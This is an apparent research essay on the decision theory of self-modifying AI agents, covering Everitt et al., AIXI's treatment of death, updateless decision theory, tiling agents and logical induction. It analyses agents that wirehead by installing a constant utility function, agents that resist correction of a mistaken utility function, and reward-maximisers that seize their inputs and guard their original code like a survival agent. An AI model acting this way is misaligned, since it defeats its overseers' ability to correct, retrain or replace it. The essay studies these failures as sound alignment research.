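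The chess-playing agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so no future is worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent keeps its utility function, it will average 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of 5. If it installs the constant function, it will play carelessly and average only 0.1 a step by the old function.

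| Agent | Keep | Install the constant function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Install |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Installing the constant utility function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The guarantee covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might act badly in circumstances that never arise.

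Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an optimal agent need never modify itself, provided that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which are safe only while they happen to break ties in favour of staying the same. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

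A realistic agent is safe only by the standards it starts with. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or learns new values. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) requires the agent to prove that a change is safe, which creates further difficulties.

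### Borrowing a successor's credences

Everitt and colleagues apply their distinction to utility functions and policies, not to credences, but their hedonistic agent seems comparable to one that adopts its successor's certainty. The hedonistic agent evaluates a change using preferences it will have only after making the change. An agent that is certain it will survive because its successor will be certain of having survived evaluates a change using a belief it will have only if the change works. A realistic agent would predict its successor's credences, as it predicts its successor's actions, and then weigh the outcomes using its own current credences.

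The comparison is imperfect. The chess agent will be satisfied only because it chose a utility function that is always satisfied, whereas a successor that is certain it survived is right, and its certainty requires no tampering. But an agent that adopts this certainty before the modification ignores the cases in which nobody will be left to have it.

The parallel is closer when a change affects the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose an agent with compiler B can safely edit one line of its code, and the edit will make it certain that any rewrite will work. Afterwards it will face the usual choice between rewriting itself and keeping its code for 60. It can evaluate the edit with either credence:

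- By its present credence of 0.2, the edited agent would make a rewrite worth 20 and give up 60, so the edit costs 40.
- By the edited credence of 1, the edited agent would make a rewrite worth 100, so the edit gains 40.

We can treat the edit as a change of policy because it affects only what the agent does later. A realistic agent would therefore use the first calculation and leave the line unchanged.

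The agent would also refuse an edit that corrected a mistake. Suppose it has misread its label and really has compiler A. An edit that raised its credence to 0.8 would make it more accurate, but the agent would use its present credence of 0.2 to evaluate the edit and expect a loss of 40 as well. Hibbard notes that an agent can't discover a better way of predicting by looking ahead with its existing one. It has to check which predictions fit its history. The agent should therefore refuse the edit but be willing to reread the label if it doubts the first reading enough.

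This advice assumes that the agent's records and its way of learning from them remain intact. Orseau and Ring treat the agent's memory as part of the environment, so the environment can alter it, and show that in some environments only random behaviour can then be optimal. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that the usual structure of self-reference collapses when agents can modify even what they were holding fixed in order to modify the rest. A realistic agent needs to hold something fixed in this way, because it needs its present utility function and beliefs to judge a change.

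### What a failed rewrite looks like

The agent never comes to an end in Everitt and colleagues' model. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations always sum to 1, so it is certain to observe something next. They also assume that beliefs are *modification-independent*, meaning that the probability of an observation depends on what the agent has done in the world and what it has seen, but not on how it has changed itself. They consider this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals are fairly secure.

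Assuming that the agent will keep making observations is a much stronger assumption when a rewrite may destroy the agent, because the rewrite then affects whether there are any later observations. We can avoid this assumption by representing failure as a useless policy. Suppose the agent's next observation will include the reading from the quantum device. With compiler B, the agent installs a policy that acts as a good successor if the reading is favourable, which has a probability of 0.2, and otherwise does nothing for ever. A realistic agent values this policy at (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20, which is less than the 60 it expects from its old code, so it keeps the old code. An ignorant agent expects to go on using its old policy whatever happens, so it values both options at 60 and might overwrite itself for no reason.

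In this representation, the agent's utility function still scores the world after the agent has stopped doing anything useful. The model therefore includes the all-outcomes premise that Papineau defended, and there is no missing outcome to exclude by renormalising. If we dropped modification-independence instead, we could still calculate the realistic value of a rewrite, but Everitt and colleagues' proof that later policies are as good as the first would no longer apply.

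A model by Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, suits the compilers better. The agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and change it. The agent may propose new code, but the environment decides which code runs next. If o is what the agent observes and c is the code that the environment returns, the value of action a after history h is

v(h, a) = Σ P(o, c | h, a) × [w·u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

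where the sum covers every pair of o and c, w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the agent is looking, and c(h′) is the action that the returned code would choose. Since P(o, c | h, a) can depend on the code that the agent proposed, the agent can represent a rewrite with a 0.2 chance of working directly. With compiler B, the environment returns the successor's code with probability 0.2 and useless code with probability 0.8, so the rewrite is again worth 20.

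Ring and Orseau call agents in this position mortal. The idea came from their companion paper of the same year, in which an agent could change its code so that it no longer pursued its utility function. LessWrong's page on the *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment they discuss, describes an agent that is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises utility should accept if the offer is genuine. If the reward is worth 100, refusing is worth 60 and accepting a false offer is worth 0, it should accept when its credence that the offer is genuine is above 0.6. The agent can take its own end into account when making this choice, because these values include what happens afterwards.

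Ring and Orseau also describe a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 while its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This is a much stricter idea of survival than having a successor that the original agent would accept. A survival agent would turn down even a rewrite that was certain to work, because it assigns a utility of 0 to having new code, the same as to having no code at all.

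They argue that an agent designed to maximise reward can end up behaving like a survival agent. Suppose it can control its own inputs and so give itself the maximum reward at every step. It can then lose reward only if something replaces its code with a program that doesn't do this. In the simple case they analyse, the agent gets full reward exactly when its original code is intact, so it makes the same choices as a survival agent. Their arguments are less rigorous than proofs, and they give this one only for an agent that already knows its environment.

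In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment carries out all of the agent's computations. The end of the agent is then an event in the environment, and the agent can give it a probability like any other event.

### Small errors over many rewrites

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if an agent's choices can be worse than the best available by some small amount ε. If the agent can't modify itself, its policy can stay within ε of the best at every step. If it can, the expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

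min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss an agent can tolerate grows exponentially over time, until it can tolerate losing everything, because it discounts future value. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value of the agent's first choice by only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can tolerate a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of ε = 0.1, the agent's expected value at the start is within 0.1 of the best possible, out of a maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 1 by step 23 and to the full 10 by step 45. The agent could even install code that would destroy it at step 45, because losing everything from then on would reduce its expected value at the start by at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

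These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that agents would usually do so badly. They note that an agent that cared only about discounted utility would have nothing to regret. But designers often add discounting to make the calculations manageable, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1.

Wrong beliefs have a different effect. Suppose the agent chooses perfectly by its own lights, but the probability it gives to an event can be wrong by up to ε. Tětek and colleagues show that its loss is at most

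2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

at every step, however often it modifies itself. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Errors of 0.01 in the utility function cost at most 0.2. These losses don't grow, because the agent never installs a successor that it considers worse than itself.

This is some reassurance for an agent whose estimate of a risk is slightly off, but not for one that adopts its successor's certainty. If we represent failure as an ordinary observation, an agent that has compiler B and is sure it will survive has a credence that is off by 0.8. The formula then limits its loss to about 17.6, which is more than the 10 it could possibly lose, so the limit guarantees nothing. Tětek and colleagues also keep the assumption that beliefs are modification-independent. Their result doesn't cover a series of rewrites that each accidentally make the agent's beliefs a little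 worse.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe, updates the weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what very intelligent agents might do.

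Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations may sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. An agent in this framework chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if no observation comes, it can't act again.

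For example, suppose a risky action leads to a green light with probability 0.54 and a red light with probability 0.36. The total is 0.9, so the probability of death is 0.1. If the green light brings a reward of 1 and the red light 0.5, the expected reward is

(0.54 × 1) + (0.36 × 0.5) = 0.72

One could make the probabilities sum to 1 by dividing each of them by 0.9, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The expected reward is then

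(0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

This method, called Solomonoff normalisation, is the same calculation as renormalising over the outcomes with a successor. It can change the agent's decision. If a safe action always produces an amber light with a reward of 0.75, an agent that uses the original probabilities chooses it, while one that divides them by 0.9 chooses the risky action.

AIXI in its usual form takes the risk of death into account because it doesn't rescale its probabilities to sum to 1, and the shortfall represents the chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent also behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody has written that value into its code.

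This makes the agent sensitive to changes that should be irrelevant. Adding the same number to every utility normally makes no difference, but here the value of death stays at 0. Suppose we use the values from the compiler example as rewards and add a constant to the two the agent can receive.

| Added to each reward | Keep | Rewrite, compiler A | Rewrite, compiler B | Rewrites with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
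| 0 | 60 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | A only |
| 900 | 960 | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | Neither |
| −110 | −50 | 0.8 × −10 = −8 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | A or B |

In the last row, the agent prefers compiler B to compiler A because B is more likely to kill it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if no reward is negative, and will seek it if every reward is negative. They suggest that designers might use this for safety by building an agent that, once capable enough, would destroy itself instead of making itself more intelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. Designers who don't want this effect can add an explicit death state and choose its reward, which they can then shift along with the others.

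### Growing confidence in survival

For any risky environment, there is a safe one whose predictions match the risky one's after its probabilities are renormalised. In the example with the lights, the safe environment shows green with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4, and it never kills the agent. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its credence in the risky environment can only fall relative to its credence in the safe one. Each time AIXI survives a step where the risky environment's probabilities add up to 0.9, the ratio of its credence in the risky environment to its credence in the safe one is multiplied by 0.9.

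Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each.

| Steps survived | Chance of lasting this long if the environment is risky | Credence that it is risky | Estimated risk of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

If the environment is risky, the chance of dying at the next step is 0.1 in every row. Martin and colleagues also show that, under some technical conditions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the real risk. This limit applies only to agents that survive forever, and the chance of that would be 0 if the risk stayed at 0.1 a step.

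The agent is learning from its survival in the ordinary way, as an operator watching it would, though the result may look like the survivor's certainty again. The successor with an unknown compiler never became this confident, because even compiler A had a 0.2 chance of killing it.

More worryingly, AIXI always gives some credence to the safe twin, and nothing it observes can favour the risky environment over the twin. Even if it watched a thousand similar agents die, both hypotheses could predict those deaths equally well and differ only about whether AIXI itself would die. AIXI therefore gives some initial weight to an idea most people would dismiss, that a danger kills everyone but them, and each narrow escape adds to that weight.

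However, AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its survival gives it no evidence about jumping, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, an agent that had survived for years without a rewrite would have no reason to think rewrites were safe, though one that had survived many rewrites might come to think so.

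### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the shortfall has much to do with death. A program that stops producing output may be a poor predictor with no further predictions to make, rather than a description of a world in which the agent dies. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death, and propose that we could equally treat it as ignorance about what the agent will observe next.

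On this reading, the missing 0.1 in the example belongs to some observation or other, but the agent can't say which. The probability of a green light could be anything from 0.54 to 0.64, and the probability of a red light anything from 0.36 to 0.46. Instead of a single probability distribution, the agent has a *credal set*, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability it had originally. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate actions with a mathematical tool called the Choquet integral, which in this setting gives the expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For the risky action, the worst distribution gives all of the missing probability to the red light:

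(0.54 × 1) + (0.46 × 0.5) = 0.77

This is more than the 0.75 from the safe action, so the agent takes the risk.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the differences are larger. At every step, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

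| How the agent treats the missing probability | Risky action in the example with the lights | Always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As death | 0.72 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.77 | 4/3 |
| By renormalising | 0.80 | 2 |
| Value of the safe alternative | 0.75 | 1 |

In both cases only the agent that treats the shortfall as death chooses safety. The agent that assumes the worst is less cautious because it assumes only the worst *observations*, and the lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, which is better than the 0 that goes with death. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is an endless series of zeros, and the two readings give the same value. We therefore can't tell from AIXI's usual behaviour which reading is correct.

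Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that someone might find a philosophical justification for normalising instead. Normalising seems reasonable for pure prediction, but much less so for an agent whose choice affects whether it will observe anything.

Treating the shortfall as ignorance doesn't suit the compilers either. The literal reading is correct for compiler B, because the agent knows that a failed rewrite leaves nothing running, so the missing 0.8 isn't the probability of an observation it can't identify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also adopts the literal reading, treating a shortfall after a sequence of observations as the probability that the sequence ends there. But AIXI's total shortfall combines programs that describe the agent's destruction with programs that have merely stopped, and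 the agent may need to treat these differently.

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised version of AIXI at least removes the arbitrary value of death. Its utility function covers histories that end as well as histories that go on for ever, so designers can give a failed rewrite whatever value they think it deserves. The probabilities of all these histories sum to 1, and adding a constant to every utility no longer changes what the agent does. However, the agent's values can become harder to approximate. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value ever more closely from below, but this isn't generally possible when designers can assign any value to the end of a history.

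## Choosing a successor's rules from earlier probabilities

An agent that has read the label "B" normally has no reason to keep giving compiler A a weight of 0.5. But some decision theorists think an agent should sometimes act on the probabilities it had before it learned its situation. Their examples usually involve someone who can predict the agent's choices, so what the agent gets in one situation depends on what it would have done in another.

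### A predictor that rewards a policy

Suppose the random process assigns a compiler and the agent then reads its label. If the label is "B", a predictor asks the agent to give up 30 units of utility. If the label is "A", the predictor gives the agent 100 units, provided the agent would have given up the 30 with compiler B. The predictor has studied the agent's code and is never wrong. The agent knows all this in advance, and neither transfer affects any later rewrite.

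Before the assignment, a policy of paying is worth

(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 30) = 35

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But once the agent has read "B", it knows that paying will cost it 30 and bring it nothing.

This is a version of *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009 with a coin toss and sums of money. Wei Dai described a way to handle such cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the set of probabilities it started with, and follows that policy whatever it observes. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the agent can finish this calculation before it receives any input. It then only has to look up what its policy prescribes for the input it gets.

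An updateless agent that reads "B" therefore pays the 30. It can do so while certain that it has compiler B, because it uses the 0.5 only as a weight for comparing policies.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, uses the prior but chooses the action for one observation at a time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, green is worth $10(1 − r) and red is worth $5r, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, evaluates whole policies and presses green both times.

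### Rewriting to keep the policy

The two most common decision theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's page on *updateless decision theory* notes that an agent following either would refuse to pay when asked, but would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself in advance so that its successor will pay.

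According to the page, this kind of self-modification is risky too. Without the edit, the agent reads its label, rewrites its code only if it has compiler A, and expects 70. With the edit, it expects 70 + 35 = 105. If the edit has a chance r of destroying the agent, it is worth making when 105(1 − r) is more than 70, or r is below 1/3.

The relevant probabilities are those the agent has when it makes the edit. Suppose it already has its compiler but hasn't read the label, and the predictor is about to examine its code. The agent can run one trial on a disposable program before deciding whether to add the line "pay if the label reads B".

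| When the agent decides | Credence in compiler A | Value of adding the line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.5 | 35 |
| After a successful trial | 0.8 | 80 − 6 = 74 |
| After a failed trial | 0.2 | 20 − 24 = −4 |

An agent that adds the line before the trial commits its successor to paying even if the trial fails. After a failure, the successor's credence in compiler A will drop to 0.2 like anyone else's, but it will still treat the predictor according to its predecessor's credence of 0.5.

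So far this requires no unusual decision theory, because the agent is using its present credences to choose what its successor will do. UDT becomes controversial when the agent never made the edit. If the predictor examined the code long ago, an agent following causal decision theory gains nothing by adding the line today, but an updateless agent would pay anyway. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, suggests that this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made their commitments. It could matter more for a program, since anyone with an old copy can run it to see what it does.

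An updateless agent can still take some evidence into account. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which the agent sees some practice tosses of a biased coin before the toss that counts. The best policy uses the practice tosses if the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, but ignores them if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen.

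Suppose the trial fails, and with compiler A the predictor pays only agents that would have paid with compiler B after a failed trial. Paying is then worth −4, and an updateless agent refuses. It pays only after a successful trial, a policy worth 0.5 × 74 = 37 by the prior, compared with 35 for always paying. But if the predictor pays 100 times the overall probability that the agent would have paid with compiler B, the agent should always pay. UDT gives the same answer as ordinary updating unless the agent's choice after one piece of evidence affects what it gets after another.

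### Objections to paying

The obvious objection is that an agent with compiler B gives up 30 and gets nothing in return. UDT's defenders reply that agents who give up the 30 do better on average. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz answers a similar argument for a close relative of UDT. In one case, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Schwarz agrees that people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer. But taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the first, so he thinks that taking both is rational and that the predictor rewards irrationality.

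In William MacAskill's *Bomb* case, you can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, and taking that box will kill you. In the forum post's version, taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. A long-dead predictor, which makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box nearly always avoids the glitter safely, because the predictor would nearly always have left that box empty. An updateless agent that cares enough about avoiding the glitter therefore takes the left-hand box, knowing that it will die.

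The post replies by separating the question of which commitments to make from the question of whether keeping them is rational at the time. Nearly everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance if you can. For example, if a blackmailer threatens only people it predicts will pay, you would want to make yourself unable to pay. The post suggests treating UDT as a theory of which commitments to make and leaving the second question open. It compares this with philosophical work on binding, such as Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" and Christopher Meacham's proposal that you should do as you would have bound yourself to do. The post states a personal preference for a more ambitious defence of UDT, but the modest one seems sufficient for an agent that can edit its own code.

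Abram Demski rejects this truce in the essay *coherent care*. He contrasts an adviser, who tells an agent what to do given its present beliefs, with a designer, who tests how well a decision procedure does on a problem on average. He thinks the designer's approach defines decision problems better. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make one of its decisions work against another. An agent that refuses to pay with compiler B saves 30 at the expense of the 100 it would have received with compiler A. Schwarz could reply that if the compiler is B, no one has actually lost the 100.

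An agent writing its successor's code is a designer, so Demski's approach suits it well. But Demski also introduces a condition called calibration, which requires the beliefs a problem gives a decision procedure to match what happens when that procedure runs. He thinks it is unfair to blame a procedure for a bad result if it started with false beliefs. An agent that begins the rewrite with compiler B and a credence of 1 in survival isn't calibrated, because only a fifth of such rewrites leave a successor. Judging rules from a designer's perspective therefore doesn't support starting from the survivor's certainty.

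UDT also needs a good prior, which Demski considers a real drawback. If the prior gives compiler A a probability of 0.5 but the random process picks it only one time in ten, a policy of paying is worth 10 − 27 = −17. An agent committed to the wrong prior may keep paying after it discovers the mistake. The problem is worse for an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows, because its earliest beliefs may be close to arbitrary. LessWrong's page on *open minded updatelessness* accepts that UDT in some senses doesn't learn, and describes proposals that let some probabilities change without updating fully on the evidence.

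### The compilers without a predictor

In the original example, nobody rewards the agent for what it would have done with the other compiler. If the agent can read its label, it has four possible policies.

| Policy | Value with compiler A | Value with compiler B | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewrite | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Rewrite only with A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Rewrite only with B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
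| Never rewrite | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The best policy is to rewrite only with compiler A. An agent that decides after reading the label does the same. An agent that can't read the label has to act the same way with either compiler, so its best policy is to keep its old code. In each case the updateless agent makes the same choice as the agent that uses its current knowledge.

They agree because nothing the agent does with one compiler affects the outcome with the other. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the universe as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm with some input. An agent can ignore any program that never calls it with its present input and does not depend on the agent's output. Dai adds that the agent does not need to set the probabilities of such programs to 0 and renormalise.

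An agent that has read "B" can ignore the possibility of compiler A on these grounds, but not the possibility that its rewrite will fail. The rewrite can fail only if the agent chooses to rewrite, so failure depends on the agent's output. The agent therefore has to count failure at its full weight, and neither method gives survival a probability of 1.

A different predictor could still lead an updateless agent to destroy itself. Suppose it pays 100 to an agent with compiler A if that agent would have rewritten itself with compiler B. The policy of always rewriting is then worth

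0.5 × (80 + 100) + 0.5 × 20 = 100

compared with 70 for rewriting only with A. An updateless agent that turns out to have compiler B will overwrite its code while correctly believing that it has only a 0.2 chance of surviving. If the payment were below 40, it would keep its old code. An agent that renormalises would go ahead without any payment.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

An agent that chooses rules for its successor also has to trust the successor to apply them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent chooses the successor's exact design but can't work out in advance everything it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 under the name *tiling agents*. A property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so it repeats across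 generations like the pattern on a tiled floor. They also held that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its individual actions, which Demski and colleagues call the Vingean principle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the agent and its successor both reason in a mathematical theory T. Before activating the successor, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. For any statement P, it would need to prove in T that

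if T proves P, then P

According to Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove this only if T also proves P. Let P be "0 = 1". If the agent could prove in T that its successor's proofs are always reliable, it could also prove that 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. An agent with a consistent theory therefore can't give its successor this general guarantee.

The difficulty arises even if the rewrite is certain to work. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning even before the modification. One remedy it suggests is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying agent might mean restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite. It also mentions constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating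 the next, and their proving power never falls below a chosen level.

Other kinds of reasoning face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about sentences referring to themselves, and it presents two alternatives that don't. *Working through a small tiling result* examines a small agent that should take a chocolate and approve only successors that meet the same standard. The agent fails to approve even itself because, according to the post, a proof of fixed length would have to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. The post restores self-trust by changing what the agent has to prove.

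### Trusting later beliefs without a proof

An agent can avoid some of these problems by settling for high probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes more. It treats the probabilities as market prices and chooses them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

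Such an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, can learn to trust a source before it can check everything the source produces. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that its own axioms won't lead to a contradiction within any number of steps that a computable function can specify. It never becomes certain that they are consistent in general, so it doesn't have the guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out.

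Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. If φ is a mathematical statement, then roughly

P(φ) now ≈ expected value of P(φ) later

and

P(φ, given that P(φ) later is above p) now is at least about p

If an inductor learned that it would later consider a statement more than 95% likely, its present probability for the statement would be at least about 95%, even if it now finds the statement unlikely. Paradoxes are an exception, such as the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor's present probability on that supposition is close to 0. The theorem allows for such cases by slightly blurring the probability threshold.

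These results resemble Reflection and have the same limitation when the agent may not survive. *Logical Induction* concerns an endless series of daily belief states, so there is always a later state to trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same idea, uses a "deferral function" to choose which later self the inductor defers to. If the machine running the inductor may be destroyed, the function can pick a day on which nothing is running. A mathematician could still calculate what the inductor would have believed that day, but those would be the beliefs of an inductor that was never destroyed.

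The later state is also the same algorithm after more thought, whereas a rewrite may replace the algorithm. The theorems describe long-run behaviour over an infinite sequence of statements and set no limit on how long the inductor may take to get things right, so they guarantee nothing about one particular rewrite. Demski has since turned to the more general question of when one reasoner should trust a different one. He models human scientific progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research-mentoring programme.

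### The results in *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which updateless agents have no reason to modify themselves. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. For every self-modifying action, they imagine another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent's code unchanged. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron, for instance, could instead pretend to use the iron. They then ask whether the agent could do as well by leaving its code alone and behaving as the modified agent would.

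The answer for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. If only an agent's outward behaviour affects its results, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that doesn't. But a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision, so we learn little about trust from this result. The paper's main result is about UDT 1.0 and relies on five assumptions.

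| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and then behaving as it would have dictated |
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes the response to just one other observation, and doesn't force further modifications |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its later best choice to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice it could name now |
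| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best later action, considered alone, also belongs to the best combined plan |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will do |

Under these assumptions, an agent that uses UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It can reach this conclusion without predicting its later choices, as the Vingean principle requires. Demski and colleagues admit that the restrictions on self-modification are severe, and they think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average over many rounds of learning.

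The result doesn't apply to the compilers. The rewrite replaces all of the agent's code, which violates Limited Self-Modification. It can also destroy the agent, while pretending to rewrite can't, which violates Fine-Grained Fairness. The model also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work. Demski's *understanding trust project update* reports that a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. That is much closer to the situation of an agent with compiler B, which must weigh a 0.8 chance that its computation will end.

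Learning from experience may not help either. Demski and colleagues expect that more realistic theorems will still have to limit self-modification, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is if there is never a point when it has seen all the consequences.

Nor does the fact that a rule tiles show that it is a good rule. Suppose an agent that renormalises is choosing a policy for its successor before the random process assigns a compiler. It values "always rewrite" at 100, since every surviving case is a success. If it rewrites only with compiler A, the surviving cases are a success with probability 0.4 and the old code with probability 0.5, so it values this policy at

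(0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) / 0.9 = 78

It would therefore want its successor to keep renormalising. An agent that used the prior without renormalising would value the two policies at 50 and 70, and would leave renormalisation out of its successor's code.

### A rule for beliefs before and after the rewrite

None of this work gives an agent a reason to adopt a belief that its successor will have only because it survived.

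We can see this by letting an updateless agent choose its own credences. Dai's post includes an agent that predicts the colours of balls as someone draws them from an urn, and scores points for accuracy. The best policy by the prior is to predict each colour in proportion to the balls that remain, which is what ordinary updating would recommend. An agent with compiler B that is going to rewrite itself can choose a policy for its credence in survival in the same way. Let x be its credence before the rewrite and y its successor's credence afterwards, and penalise each by its squared error. The expected total penalty is

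0.2(1 − x)² + 0.8x² + 0.2(1 − y)²

which is smallest when x is 0.2 and y is 1. The agent's own credence counts in every case, while the successor's counts only if the rewrite works.

The agent would have to use a single credence only if it couldn't tell whether it had already made the rewrite. In that case y equals x, and the penalty is 0.4(1 − x)² + 0.8x², which is smallest when x is 1/3. So even an agent in this position should think that the rewrite has probably failed or will probably fail.
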